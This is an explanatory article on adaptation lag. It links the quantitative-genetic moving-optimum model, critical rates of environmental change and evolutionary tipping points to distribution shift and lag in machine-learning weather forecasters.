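# Adaptation lag: how evolution and learning follow changing environments, and when they fail

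## Moving targets, lag and distribution shift

Adaptation lag is how far an adapting system trails behind changing conditions. Evolutionary biologists find it in populations whose traits suit the climate of some decades ago. In machine learning, it appears in models whose predictions fit old data better than new data. The cause is the same in both fields. Natural selection and learning algorithms adjust a system according to how it performed under past conditions, so the adjustment comes late if conditions have since changed.

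In *Catch me if you can*, Leventhal and Exposito-Alonso (2026) measured adaptation lag in the thale cress *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small annual weed that geneticists use as their standard plant. They pooled 42 field trials in which researchers had sown seed from about 1,600 populations in gardens warmer or colder than the places the seed came from. A population that matched its home climate would do best in a garden as warm as home, but on average these populations did best in gardens about 1.91 °C cooler than home (95% interval 0.99 to 3.18). The signal was too weak to detect in any single trial.

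Neural networks that forecast the weather can lag behind a changing climate. FourCastNet was trained on a reconstruction of past weather from 1979 to 2015, and Pangu-Weather on one from 1979 to 2017, so the midpoint of their training records is around 1997. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, checked both models' forecasts for the northern winters of 2020 to 2025. Over land, the forecast temperatures most resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts were 0.45 °C too cold on average, and 0.91 °C too cold in the hottest tenth of cases.

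A mismatch of this kind does not prove lag. Trees may do badly at home because a few unrepresentative colonists founded the stand, a possibility that *The Potential of Aspen Clonal Forestry in Alberta* raises about its own finding that aspens grew better when foresters moved them north. *Causes of maladaptation* (Brady, Bolnick and colleagues, 2019) lists a moving optimum as one of nine ways a population can end up poorly adapted. Lag may not explain Pangu-Weather's errors either. According to *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026), its ten-day forecasts drift colder by about 0.03 °C a day for both 1955 and 2023, whereas a model stuck in the climate of the 1990s should err warm in 1955. Still, the broader pattern favours lag. Landsberg and Barnes cite tests of three weather models that generally erred warm in 1955, slightly cold in 2023 and far too cold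 in a simulated 2049.

### Lag and what it costs

The optimum, θ, is the trait value or model setting that does best in the current environment. The lag is the distance between θ and the adapter's current state, x, such as the mean flowering date of a population or a weight in a neural network. The response rate, s, is the fraction of the lag that the adapter closes in one generation or update. If the optimum moves at a steady rate, k is the distance it moves in that time.

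In 1976, the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the term "lag load" for the fitness a population loses because it is not at its optimum. It equals (W_opt − W̄)/W_opt, where W_opt is the fitness of the optimal type and W̄ is the population's mean fitness. Definitions of the optimum vary a little. *Substitution load revisited* defines the optimal type as a genotype with every beneficial variant now circulating in the population. In *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) use the optimal trait value instead, and separate the lag load from the fitness lost because individuals vary around the mean. Their version carries over easily to learning algorithms, where the lag load is the model's current error minus its error at its best setting.

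Near the optimum, this load grows with the square of the lag, so doubling the lag about quadruples the loss. This follows from the usual assumption that fitness falls away from the optimum along a bell curve, the top of which is close to a parabola. For *Arabidopsis* the curve is very flat. On the one that Leventhal and Exposito-Alonso fitted, a lag of 1.91 °C reduces fitness by roughly 0.2% a year. That loss is small, but the plant is an annual, so it compounds every year with each new generation.

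### The simplest tracker

Suppose an adapter closes a fixed fraction of the gap at every step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + s(θ(t) − x(t)), with s between 0 and 1.

Let the optimum move steadily, θ(t+1) = θ(t) + k, and write L(t) = θ(t) − x(t) for the lag. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

L(t+1) = (1 − s)L(t) + k.

At each step, then, the adapter removes sL from the lag and the environment adds k. While the lag is small the environment adds more than the adapter removes, and the lag grows. It stops growing when sL = k, that is, at

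L = k/s.

Any deviation from this value shrinks by a factor of 1 − s each step, so the starting point soon stops mattering. Dividing the lag by k gives the delay in time, which means the adapter is now where the optimum was 1/s steps ago. A faster trend increases the distance between the adapter and the optimum but doesn't change this delay.

With s = 0.1 and k = 1, an adapter that starts at the optimum has a lag of 1 after the first step, then 1.9, then 2.71, and about 9 after 22 steps. The lag levels off at 10, where the adapter's correction of a tenth of the gap equals the distance the optimum moves each step. If the trend doubles to k = 2, the lag settles at 20 and the lag load roughly quadruples, but the delay is still ten steps, and only a higher response rate would shorten it.

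x lags behind the optimum because repeated updates make it a weighted average of past optima, with weight s on the latest, s(1 − s) on the one before, and so on. The average age of those optima, using the same weights, is 1/s steps.

Engineers use this rule unchanged. In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the weather model Aurora a running memory of its regional errors, b, updated by b ← (1 − α)b + αr, where r is the latest error left after a separate, weather-dependent correction. This is the tracker with α in place of s. They let the model learn from 1959 to 1968, then ran it through 1969 to 2022 in order. The further the distribution of surface temperatures had moved from the reference decade, the larger the uncorrected model's errors were and the more the whole correction method helped. The uncorrected model is the limiting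 case s = 0. It closes none of the gap, so under a steady trend its lag grows by k at every step.

Landsberg and Barnes also included a benchmark at the opposite extreme, a "forecast" that repeats the weather of nine days earlier. It is crude, but it uses new data every day, and the climate barely changes in nine days. Its mean winter temperatures matched those of 2020 to 2025.

### Selection and gradient descent as trackers

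Near an optimum, natural selection reduces to the same rule. The breeder's equation, in the form the geneticist Russell Lande gave it, makes the change in a population's mean trait per generation equal to genetic variance times selection gradient: Δx = σ_g² β. Genetic variance, σ_g², is the heritable part of the differences between individuals, and the selection gradient, β, is the slope of log mean fitness against the mean trait. If fitness follows a bell curve of squared width ω² around θ, and the trait has total variance σ_p², that slope is (θ − x)/(ω² + σ_p²). Hence

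Δx = [σ_g²/(ω² + σ_p²)](θ − x),

the form in which *Global change, life-history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue* writes selection on each life stage, before adding the effects of correlated traits. The bracket is the response rate. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* gives it as s = σ_g²/(σ_g² + V_s), where V_s adds the non-heritable variance of the trait to ω². A population with genetic variance 1, non-heritable variance 1 and ω² = 8 has s = 1/10, the value in the worked example, and trails a steadily moving optimum by ten generations.

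Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, moves each setting a little way down the slope of the error. Close to its minimum the error is approximately (μ/2)(x − θ)², where μ measures how sharply the valley curves. The slope is μ(x − θ), and a step with learning rate η gives

x(t+1) = x(t) + ημ(θ(t) − x(t)).

So s = ημ, and a learning rate of 0.05 in a valley of curvature 2 again gives 0.1. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, proved bounds for the general case, with many parameters, noisy gradients and a minimum that may move randomly. Their bound on the expected squared distance from the minimum contains a drift term, (Δ/μη)², where Δ limits how far the minimum moves per step. This is (k/s)² in different notation. A second term, for noise, grows with η, so a learner cannot simply take the largest step available.

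The likeness goes further than one trait and one bell curve. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an identity that evolutionary biologists use to divide up change. Take a population of variants with trait values x and relative fitness w. The change in the mean trait is then

Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(wΔx).

The covariance covers the variants that become more or less common, and the expectation covers changes in the variants themselves. A regression of fitness on the trait turns the covariance into a slope times a variance. With several traits the slopes form a vector f and the variances a matrix M, and after adding noise Frank arrives at

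Δx = Mf + b + ξ.

Here f is the force towards better performance, M rescales it, b is bias (any change that does not come from the force, such as momentum in an optimizer) and ξ is random noise. As the variants get closer together, the regression slopes approach ordinary gradients, and in the limit the formula describes a single set of parameters, as in a neural network. M is the matrix of genetic covariances in Lande's equation and the learning rate in plain gradient descent. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature μ, so in one dimension M = 1/μ. Near the optimum, its response rate is therefore 1 and it trails by a single step. When b and ξ are zero and the force is proportional to the gap, the formula reduces to the tracker.

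Frank states that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Because it holds for any update, it predicts no particular lag until someone supplies M and f for the case at hand.

### Where the likeness stops

An engineer sets M through the learning rate and can raise it at any time, but a population depends on the genetic variance it inherited, which can run out. That variance also changes as the optimum moves. Kopp and Matuszewski report that in large populations, selection by a moving optimum can raise genetic variance up to fourfold, because previously rare variants become common. Populations with an effective size below two or three hundred get almost none of this increase. For a real population, k/s with a constant s is therefore a short-term approximation.

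The analogy also fails because a lagging population can shrink. If mean fitness drops below one surviving offspring per individual, the population declines and loses genetic variance, which lowers s and lets the lag grow further. There is therefore a critical rate, k_c, the fastest steady change a population can follow without going extinct. Selection doesn't prevent extinction, because it depends on differences in fitness between individuals, while survival depends on their absolute fitness. A population can therefore die out while evolving quickly. A lagging model, by contrast, keeps all its weights and its learning rate however bad its predictions become, and it can return to the optimum if the environment slows down.

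By an engineer's standards, selection also uses evidence inefficiently. In one common model of selection, genotype frequencies change exactly as a Bayesian's beliefs would, with relative fitness serving as the evidence. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared a simulated population of two genotypes with a designed learner that could reset the mix of genotypes to the most informative proportion. The designed learner identified the fitter genotype several times faster, though its confidence fluctuated more along the way. Selection moves the population towards the fitter genotype, and so away from the mixtures that reveal most about which genotype is fitter. The simulated environment did not change, so the comparison concerns the speed of learning and bears only indirectly on lag.

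### Step, trend and fluctuation

The lag k/s applies to a steady trend, where the optimum keeps moving and the gap never closes. After a single sudden change, such as a new predator or a change of sensor, the optimum stays put and the gap is multiplied by 1 − s at every step. With s = 0.1, half of the gap is gone after about seven steps and nine tenths after 22. This lag is temporary, but a population may die out before the gap closes.

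Fluctuations are harder to classify. If the optimum changes independently each generation, a response to current conditions is as likely as not to be wrong for the next generation, so tracking the optimum brings no benefit. If good and bad years come in long runs, each run behaves much like a trend, and a population with enough genetic variance can keep up. Real environments usually combine the three kinds of change, as when a heatwave occurs in a warming region.

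### Which shifts move the optimum

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on. Researchers classify these shifts by which probabilities have changed, rather than by how the change unfolds over time.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The correct output for a given input | A pedestrian detector trained in summer meets more snowy scenes |
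| Label shift | How often each output occurs | What the inputs look like for a given output | Influenza becomes more common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept drift | The relation between inputs and correct outputs | Possibly the inputs themselves | An email about an unpaid delivery fee used to be genuine and is now usually fraud |

Concept drift moves the optimum directly by changing the correct answer for the same input. For example, a spam filter that classified an email correctly last year can be wrong about the same email now, even if no unfamiliar words have appeared.

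Label shift also changes the best prediction, which is easy to overlook when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Suppose 90% of people with influenza have a cough, as do 10% of people without it. When 1% of patients have influenza, a patient with a cough has an 8% chance of having it. When 10% of patients have influenza, that chance is 50%. Once the new frequency is known, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction, so the model doesn't need to relearn the symptoms.

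Under covariate shift, whether the best setting moves depends on the model. If the model can represent the true relation over the whole range of inputs, its best setting stays the same. A simpler model can only approximate the relation, and the best approximation depends on where the inputs lie. For example, if a straight line is fitted to outputs that are the square of the input, the best slope is 2 for inputs spread evenly around 1 and 6 for inputs spread evenly around 3, although the relation never changed. Even a flexible model can do badly where it had few training examples. Landsberg and Barnes counted two to three times as much training data at the cold extreme of recent winters as at the hot extreme, and the two weather models were furthest off in the hottest forecasts.

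Whether a change counts as concept drift or covariate shift also depends on what the model receives as input. For a forecaster with no information about carbon dioxide, a build-up of the gas can change what today's weather implies about tomorrow's, which is concept drift. If the forecaster receives the concentration as an input, the same change becomes covariate shift, because the relation holds but the inputs move into a range with fewer examples. Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2, a climate model that receives carbon dioxide levels. Its winter land temperatures for 1996 to 2010, years left out of its training data, were still 0.35 °C too cold and most closely matched the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

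## How a population follows a steadily moving optimum

A population can survive at the steady lag k/s only if its members leave enough offspring when all of them are somewhat behind the optimum. In 1993 Michael Lynch and Russell Lande combined lag and population growth in what is now called the moving-optimum model. In 1995 Reinhard Bürger and Lynch compared it with simulations that followed every individual and gene. Bürger and Krall (2004) restate the model compactly in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*. The model's main result is a formula for the critical rate, k_c.

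### Fitness around a moving peak

Take a trait such as the date on which a bird lays its eggs. Many genes each shift the date slightly, and their combined effect differs between individuals with variance σ_g². Food, weather and accidents of development add non-heritable variance, σ_e². An individual with trait value z survives to breed with probability

W(z) = exp(−(z − θ)²/(2ω²)),

a bell curve of width ω around the optimum. The optimum moves by k each generation, and the curve moves with it without changing shape. Hardly anyone has tested this last assumption, as Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, point out.

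The trait values in the population also follow a bell curve. Averaging W over them gives the mean fitness, which is a wider bell curve in the lag L:

W̄ = [ω/√(V_s + σ_g²)] · exp(−L²/(2(V_s + σ_g²))), where V_s = ω² + σ_e².

Putting the slope of ln W̄ into Lande's equation gives the same response rate as before,

s = σ_g²/(σ_g² + V_s).

The steady lag is therefore k/s. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* quotes Lynch and Lande's version of the lag, kV_s/σ_g², which is smaller by k, the distance the optimum moves in one generation.

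The logarithm of mean fitness also contains the cost, in two parts. The fitness lost because individuals vary around the mean, which Kopp and Matuszewski call the standing load, is ½ ln[(V_s + σ_g²)/ω²]. The other part is the lag load,

L²/(2(V_s + σ_g²)).

On this logarithmic scale, the lag load is the amount by which the lag reduces the population's growth rate. When the load is small, it nearly equals the proportion of fitness lost.

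### The fastest trend a population can survive

Suppose each adult produces B offspring before selection acts. The growth rate per generation, also on a log scale, is then

r = r_max − L²/(2(V_s + σ_g²)),

where r_max is ln B minus the standing load, the growth of a population whose mean is at the optimum. The population just replaces itself when the lag load has used up all of r_max, which happens at the critical lag

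L_c = √(2 r_max (V_s + σ_g²)).

The critical rate is the trend whose steady lag equals L_c. Setting k/s = L_c gives

k_c = sL_c = σ_g² √(2 r_max/(V_s + σ_g²)).

As an example, let the unit be one phenotypic standard deviation, the typical spread of the trait among individuals, so that σ_g² + σ_e² = 1. Let half the variance be heritable (σ_g² = 0.5), V_s = 20.5, and r_max = 0.2, or growth of about 22% per generation at the optimum. Then s = 0.5/21 ≈ 0.024, and the population trails the optimum by 42 generations. The critical lag is √(0.4 × 21) ≈ 2.9 standard deviations, and the critical rate k_c is about 0.07 standard deviations per generation.

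| Movement of the optimum per generation, k | Steady lag, k/s | Lag load | Growth rate, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.196 |
| 0.03 | 1.26 | 0.038 | 0.162 |
| 0.05 | 2.10 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 0.069 (= k_c) | 2.90 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 4.20 | 0.420 | −0.220 |

The load grows with the square of the lag, so it equals r_max(k/k_c)². A trend at half the critical rate therefore reduces the population's spare growth by only a quarter. The other three quarters are lost as the rate rises from half the critical rate to the critical rate.

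At k = 0.10, the lag passes 2.9 after about 49 generations, and the population begins to shrink. The trait is then evolving at 0.069 standard deviations per generation, faster than at any earlier time. As Kopp and Matuszewski stress, the population declines because even its best-adapted members have low fitness. It is not short of heritable variation at this point, but with a lag of 2.9, only about one individual in 500 reaches the current optimum.

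Some published formulas for k_c omit the 2 under the square root. The 2 is needed whenever fitness has the form exp(−L²/(2ω²)). Bürger and Krall, restating the 1995 result, include it in k_c ≈ σ_g²√(2 ln B/V_s), which ignores the standing load and assumes that σ_g² is small compared with V_s. *Phenotypic lag and population extinction in the moving-optimum model*, by Kopp, Nassar and Pardoux, correctly omits the 2 because it writes fitness as exp(−L²/σ²), where σ² stands for 2ω². In this model, populations adapt through one new mutation at a time instead of through existing variation, but k_c is still a critical lag multiplied by a response rate. The paper also shows that chance fluctuations eventually kill a finite population even when the optimum moves more slowly than k_c, although this can take an extremely long time.

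### Variation, growth and mutation

Genetic variance has the strongest effect on k_c. In the example, doubling σ_g² while V_s and r_max stay the same raises k_c from 0.07 to 0.14. Because k_c increases only with the square root of r_max, the same gain would require quadrupling r_max.

However, genetic variance also adds to the standing load. Bürger and Krall calculate the point at which more variance stops raising mean fitness. For the example population at k = 0.03, with ω² and σ_e² unchanged, that point is a genetic variance of about 0.9. Above it, the extra individuals far from the optimum lower mean fitness more than the shorter lag raises it. If the optimum stood still, any genetic variance would lower mean fitness.

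In the long run the variance has to come from mutation. Lynch, Gabriel and Wood (1991), in *Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change*, worked this out for large populations of asexual plankton. Selection removes genetic variance and mutation adds σ_m² of it per unit of time, until the two balance at σ_g² = ωσ_m. Putting this variance into their version of the model gives

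k_c = √(2 r_max σ_m²).

Quadrupling the mutational variance thus doubles the critical rate. In small sexual populations, chance loss of genetic variation matters more. Kopp and Matuszewski give an upper limit for the genetic variance there of 2N_eσ_m², where N_e is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. With the typical mutational variance of 0.001σ_e², a population with N_e = 100 can have a genetic variance of at most about 0.2σ_e², a fifth of what the example assumes.

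When an optimum moves at a fixed rate per year, it moves further per generation for species with longer generations. If it moves 0.02 standard deviations a year, an annual insect has to follow k = 0.02, but a bird with a five-year generation has to follow k = 0.10. According to Chevin and colleagues, population growth per generation is of the same order of magnitude across several groups of organisms, so species with long generations do not make up for this with faster growth and should generally tolerate only slower environmental change.

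### Why stronger selection can help

A narrower fitness curve makes each unit of lag more expensive, since the load divides L² by V_s + σ_g². It also raises the response rate and so shortens the lag. To see which effect wins, put the steady lag into the load:

lag load = k²(V_s + σ_g²)/(2σ_g⁴).

Halving V_s + σ_g² halves the lag but doubles the fitness lost at a given squared lag, so the load halves. To keep pace with the optimum, a population needs a selection gradient of k/σ_g², whatever the width of the fitness curve. On a broader curve, the gradient reaches that value farther from the optimum, so the population loses more fitness.

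Stronger selection (smaller ω²) stops helping once the standing load reduces the growth rate too much. With the example's genetic variance and B of about 1.25 held fixed, k_c rises from 0.03 at ω² = 100 to 0.07 at ω² = 20, and peaks near 0.11 when ω² is between 4 and 5. It then falls to 0.06 at ω² = 2, and when ω² is below about 1.8 the population dies out even if the optimum never moves.

These figures are calculated with genetic variance held constant, but strong selection also reduces the variance that the response needs. In the plankton model of Lynch and colleagues, the two effects cancel exactly, so ω affects their k_c only through the standing load in r_max. In Bürger and Krall's simulations of populations with at most 64 breeding adults, where mutation and selection set the variance, populations survived longest under strong selection (ω ≈ 2). The strength of selection therefore matters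 a good deal to k_c, but its effect can't be calculated from the formula without knowing what maintains the genetic variance.

### From 10% to a few percent

Bürger and Lynch put the typical maximum rate at around 10% of a phenotypic standard deviation per generation, but thought that it might be as low as 1%. The formula gives about 0.09 phenotypic standard deviations per generation, close to the higher figure, with a genetic variance of 0.3 and the parameters from their simulations (ω = 3, σ_e² = 1 and two offspring per adult).

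Kopp and Matuszewski defend 10% as a rule-of-thumb limit that real populations will seldom exceed for more than a few generations. They also found that letting a population shrink for a while, provided that at least 50 individuals remained after 50 generations, raised the limit by around 30% in large populations and made almost no difference in small ones. Traits sometimes change faster, but many individuals die. During one drought, average beak size in a population of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85% of the birds died.

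More recently, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) estimated a lower typical limit in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals each, with between 100 and 5,000 genes affecting the trait. For each population, they drew the trait variance, heritability and mutation supply at random from distributions they had fitted to published surveys of plants and animals. They also drew the width of the fitness curve and the speed of the optimum at random. The optimum stood still for 10,000 generations so that genetic variance could settle, then moved steadily until the population died out or had survived for 240,000 generations.

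Sixteen of the 120,000 simulated populations died out before the optimum moved. Of the other 119,984, only 6,158 (5.1%) lasted to the end, and the median time to extinction was 141 generations. That median overstates how long real populations would last, because the simulation restored a population to 1,000 after every generation that left survivors. The authors argue that few real populations recover after losing more than half their members in one generation. When such a loss was counted as extinction, the median fell to 47 generations.

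As the model predicts, the survivors' trait moved almost exactly as fast as their optimum, at a median of 0.030735 standard deviations per generation compared with 0.030738. Over 240,000 generations the difference adds up to less than one standard deviation, as expected if the lag opened early and then stayed constant. But the survivors were not typical, because mutation supplied them with about twice as much new variance, relative to σ_e², as the rest. When Pagel and colleagues reweighted them to match the usual supply, the median rate fell to 0.019. From these results and a theoretical k_c of 0.022, they conclude that most species can sustain a rate of at most 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation.

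### How much the simulation shows

The survival figures depend heavily on the speeds and widths that Pagel and colleagues chose. They drew the speed k uniformly from 0 to 0.3 trait units per generation and the width ω uniformly from 0 to 10, while a typical trait began with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The typical optimum thus moved one starting standard deviation per generation, ten times Bürger and Lynch's limit. If a population in the middle of both ranges (k = 0.15, ω = 5) never evolved, each member would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving after about 124 generations, which leaves about one survivor in a population of 1,000. The simulated median of 141 generations is only slightly longer, so it mostly measures how long a fast optimum takes to move so far from the population that almost none survive, even with a wide fitness curve. The 5.1% is therefore not an estimate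 of the share of wild species that can keep up with present warming.

The study used these ranges because they produced selection gradients like those in field studies. But the gradient is the lag divided by V_s + σ_g², so a fast-moving optimum with a broad curve can produce the same gradients as a slow-moving one with a narrow curve. The field data therefore don't determine the curve's width. A typical curve in this study was more than 30 starting standard deviations wide, compared with two or three in the 1995 simulations. For a given genetic variance, a broader curve lowers k_c, which probably explains part of the drop from 10% to 2–4%.

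The estimate of the sustainable rate is more reliable, because it comes from populations that did keep up. The median among these survivors was 3% of a standard deviation per generation, but a quarter of them followed an optimum that moved faster than 6.6%. The 3% figure is therefore better read as a typical tolerable speed than as a ceiling for every species. It does not outright contradict the older work of Bürger and Krall, who warned that a trend of just a few percent makes extinction almost certain for populations of up to a few hundred individuals, and that even a large population may not last long at 10% or more.

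The theoretical check needs a correction because the formula for k_c that Pagel and colleagues print lacks the factor 2, which is required when ω is the standard deviation of the fitness curve, as they define it. Leaving it out would lower k_c in the worked example from 0.069 to 0.049. If they calculated their median k_c of 0.022 from the formula as printed, the correct value is about 0.031. The survivors' optimum also moved at a median of 0.031, so with a median k_c of 0.022, some populations must have survived indefinitely above their own critical rate. The correction makes the two medians equal, and the constant refilling may account for any populations still above the limit. However, it also weakens their reported close match between theory (0.022) and the reweighted simulations (0.019). The corrected theoretical value and the simulation value are both still far below 10%.

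Breeding experiments show how strongly population growth affects the rate of evolution a population can sustain. Fruit flies under artificial selection gained bristles at about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations, several times the supposed limit. But such experiments typically discard 80–95% of the animals each generation and then restore the population to its former size. Replacing a 90% loss every generation in effect raises r_max from 0.2 to 2.3, which raises k_c in the worked example from 0.07 to 0.23. The comparison is rough because breeders select the most extreme animals instead of those nearest an optimum, but it suggests that a wild population's limit depends as much on how many deaths it can replace as on its genes.

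### Comparison with field records

To compare the limit with wild populations, Pagel and colleagues took 37 long-term records of seasonal timing, such as laying and arrival dates, from *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*. Half the records covered 29 years or more. In 25 populations, all of them birds, the events were moving earlier, at a median rate of 0.022 standard deviations a year. If a generation takes two to four years, this rate is 0.044 to 0.088 standard deviations per generation, which is higher than 68% to 86% of the k_c values calculated for the simulated survivors.

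Short records showed the fastest change. A population of scops owls changed by 0.11 standard deviations a year, but the study lasted only seven years. The trend across records of different lengths suggests a long-run rate near 0.01 a year, or 0.02 to 0.04 per generation for most birds. Another compilation shows a similar slowdown, with a median of 0.055 standard deviations per generation across all 31 populations and 0.0185 across the 12 followed for more than 20 generations. If 0.01 a year is typical, a species with a four-year generation must evolve by 0.04 per generation, the top of the proposed range. This is roughly why the researchers consider species with longer generations especially at risk.

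The agreement is weaker support than it looks. These records measure how fast traits changed, whereas k_c is the fastest the optimum can move if the population is to persist, and a population that is falling behind changes more slowly than its optimum. A population that changes by 3% per generation and persists could also have a limit of 4% or 10%. Much of the change may not be genetic either. Great tits in one 60-year study now lay earlier by 0.021 standard deviations a year, and the study's researchers attribute the trend so far to phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments.

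The simulation omits phenotypic plasticity, so its limit is too strict for species that have it. Pagel and colleagues cite a model in which great tits tolerate warming of nearly 0.5 °C a year with plasticity and 0.028 °C a year without it. They treat the higher figure with caution because the model assumes that the birds' plastic response has no drawbacks and keeps working in extreme conditions.

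Other simplifications make the limit too high. The simulated optimum moves smoothly, but random fluctuations around a trend generally make populations die out sooner. The simulated populations also evolve a single trait that can change indefinitely without harming anything else. In Bürger and Krall's simulations, the same genes also affected a second trait, whose optimum was fixed. The stronger the selection on that second trait, the sooner the population died out, partly because this selection removed mutations that would have helped the first trait follow its optimum.

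The population size of 1,000 is less of a concern when k is near the limit k_c, because Bürger and Lynch found that size then has little influence on extinction risk. It is also in line with the average effective size of 464 in a survey of 63 species. Under slower trends, larger populations are considerably safer, so the simulation may understate how long an abundant species can last. Many very abundant species also have several generations a year, so they need to evolve only a short distance in each generation.

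## Why a population that falls behind can collapse

In the moving-optimum model, the lag settles at k/s only because the selection gradient grows in proportion to the lag. Osmond and Klausmeier (2017) pointed out in *An evolutionary tipping point in a changing environment* that all earlier predictions of critical rates had effectively relied on the one fitness function that makes selection strengthen this way. With other plausible functions, the lag may never settle.

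### Selection that weakens with distance

The standard bell curve for fitness is a parabola on a log scale, so it gets steeper without limit. Real fitness may level off instead. Suppose birds laying two weeks after the best date raise very few chicks, and birds laying three weeks late raise about as few. Selection then hardly favours one group over the other.

A gradient with this property is

β = (L/V) · exp(−L²/(2w²)), where V = V_s + σ_g².

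Close to the optimum, the exponential is nearly 1, so β is close to L/V, as in the standard model. The distance w is roughly where fitness begins to level off. The derivative of β with respect to L is proportional to (1 − L²/w²) times the exponential, so β rises until L = w, where it is about 0.61w/V, and then falls towards zero. Beyond w, a population evolves more slowly the further behind it is.

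Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to a changing environment*, analysed a death rate that levels off in exactly this way. In their model of sexual reproduction, the fastest trend that the mean trait can follow equals the genetic variance times the steepest gradient, which here is

k_tip = 0.61σ_g²w/V.

The example population from the moving-optimum model had σ_g² = 0.5, V = 21 and r_max = 0.2. With w = 2.5, it behaves as follows.

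| Lag | Evolution per generation, standard model | Evolution per generation, fitness levels off | Growth rate, fitness levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.118 |
| 2.5 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.026 | −0.015 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.016 | −0.057 |

The population can't follow an optimum that moves faster than 0.036 per generation, about half the critical rate of 0.069 in the standard model. If k = 0.03, the lag settles at about 1.5. Evolution also keeps pace with the optimum at a lag of about 3.6, but that balance is unstable. Just beyond it, the population evolves slightly more slowly than the optimum moves, so the lag grows, which weakens selection and slows evolution further. A few bad years can start this process by pushing the lag past 3.6, even though k is below k_tip and the population is still growing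 at that point.

When k exceeds k_tip, about 0.036, no lag is stable. Just under this value, the lag settles at nearly 2.5 and the population's log growth rate is 0.08 per generation. Just over it, the lag keeps increasing and the log growth rate falls towards −0.10. The long-run growth rate therefore jumps from clearly positive to clearly negative without passing through zero, a pattern Osmond and Klausmeier call an evolutionary tipping point.

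The jump also depends on how badly the worst-adapted individuals do. In this example the lag load cannot exceed w²/V, or 0.30, and at the tipping point it is 39% of that, or 0.12. If r_max were above 0.30, the population would keep growing however far behind it fell. If r_max were below 0.12, growth would reach zero before the lag reached the tipping point at w, and the population would die out in the ordinary way. The tipping point determines whether the population survives only when r_max is between 0.12 and 0.30.

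A population that has fallen far behind may not recover even if the trend slows. With a lag of 5, it evolves by 0.016 per generation, so it can start to catch up only if the optimum moves more slowly than that. Before it fell this far behind, it could have persisted indefinitely with a trend of 0.03. Osmond and Klausmeier call this dependence on history evolutionary hysteresis. It creates extinction debts, which are surviving populations that will die out unless conditions improve considerably.

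It is unclear how often this happens in nature. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, include such tipping points among the main ways the shape of the fitness function can decide whether a population persists. But that shape is hard to measure. Garnier and colleagues cite evidence that selection on seasonal timing departs strongly from a parabola, which makes the standard model doubtful for the traits that climate change affects most. It would help if log fitness instead fell more steeply than a parabola far from the optimum, because the lag would then increase less than in proportion to k.

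### Losing the fittest lineage

Garnier and colleagues also modelled asexual populations, which seemed safer in one respect. When fitness levels off, they too have a maximum speed, but below it they recover from any starting lag. Weak selection lets their genetic variance grow, which makes up for the shallow fitness gradient. In the sexual model, offspring vary around their parents' average by a fixed amount, so the population's variance stays nearly constant.

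The recovery of asexual populations assumes that the population is infinite, which no real population is. An infinite population always contains some individuals at the optimum, however few, and in the long run everyone descends from them. Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of the fittest*, worked out what happens when those individuals are missing. They used the standard parabola, so the collapse they describe doesn't require fitness to level off.

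In their model each individual gives birth once per unit of time on average, and its death rate rises by half the square of its distance from the optimum. Every offspring differs from its parent by a small random mutation with standard deviation σ. (This σ measures new mutations, whereas σ_g² is the variance already present.) Crowding limits the population to a carrying capacity K, unrelated to the rate k. For an infinite population, the size as a fraction of carrying capacity is approximately

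1 − k²/(2σ²).

The fitness lost because the optimum moves is k²/(2σ²), which Hall and colleagues call the move load. When k reaches √2·σ, the load reaches 1 and the population dies out. For σ = 0.05, this happens at a k of about 0.071.

The trait values in this model form a bell curve with variance σ, centred k/σ behind the optimum. The expected number of individuals near the optimum is therefore roughly K·exp(−k²/(2σ³)). It drops below one when k exceeds

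√(2σ³ ln K).

For σ = 0.05 and K = 10,000, this speed is √(0.00025 × 9.21), or about 0.048, a third below the infinite-population limit. At that speed, the average individual is 0.96 behind the optimum, more than four standard deviations of the trait. The move load is only 0.46, so the population is still at roughly half its carrying capacity when the optimal trait disappears from it.

From then on everyone descends from the fittest individual present, which is itself behind the optimum by some distance z. This adds what Hall and colleagues call the loss load,

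z²/2 + 1.17(2zσ)^(2/3).

The first part is the extra death rate of the fittest individual, and the second corrects for the population being sparse near its leading edge. Suppose k = 0.06, where the move load is 0.72. If the fittest individual is 0.3 short of the optimum, the loss load is 0.16 and the population shrinks from 28% to 12% of its carrying capacity. If the shortfall is 0.5, the loss load is 0.28, so the two loads add up to 1 and the population dies out. A smaller population also has fewer individuals at its leading edge, so its fittest member tends to be further behind, which raises the loss load further.

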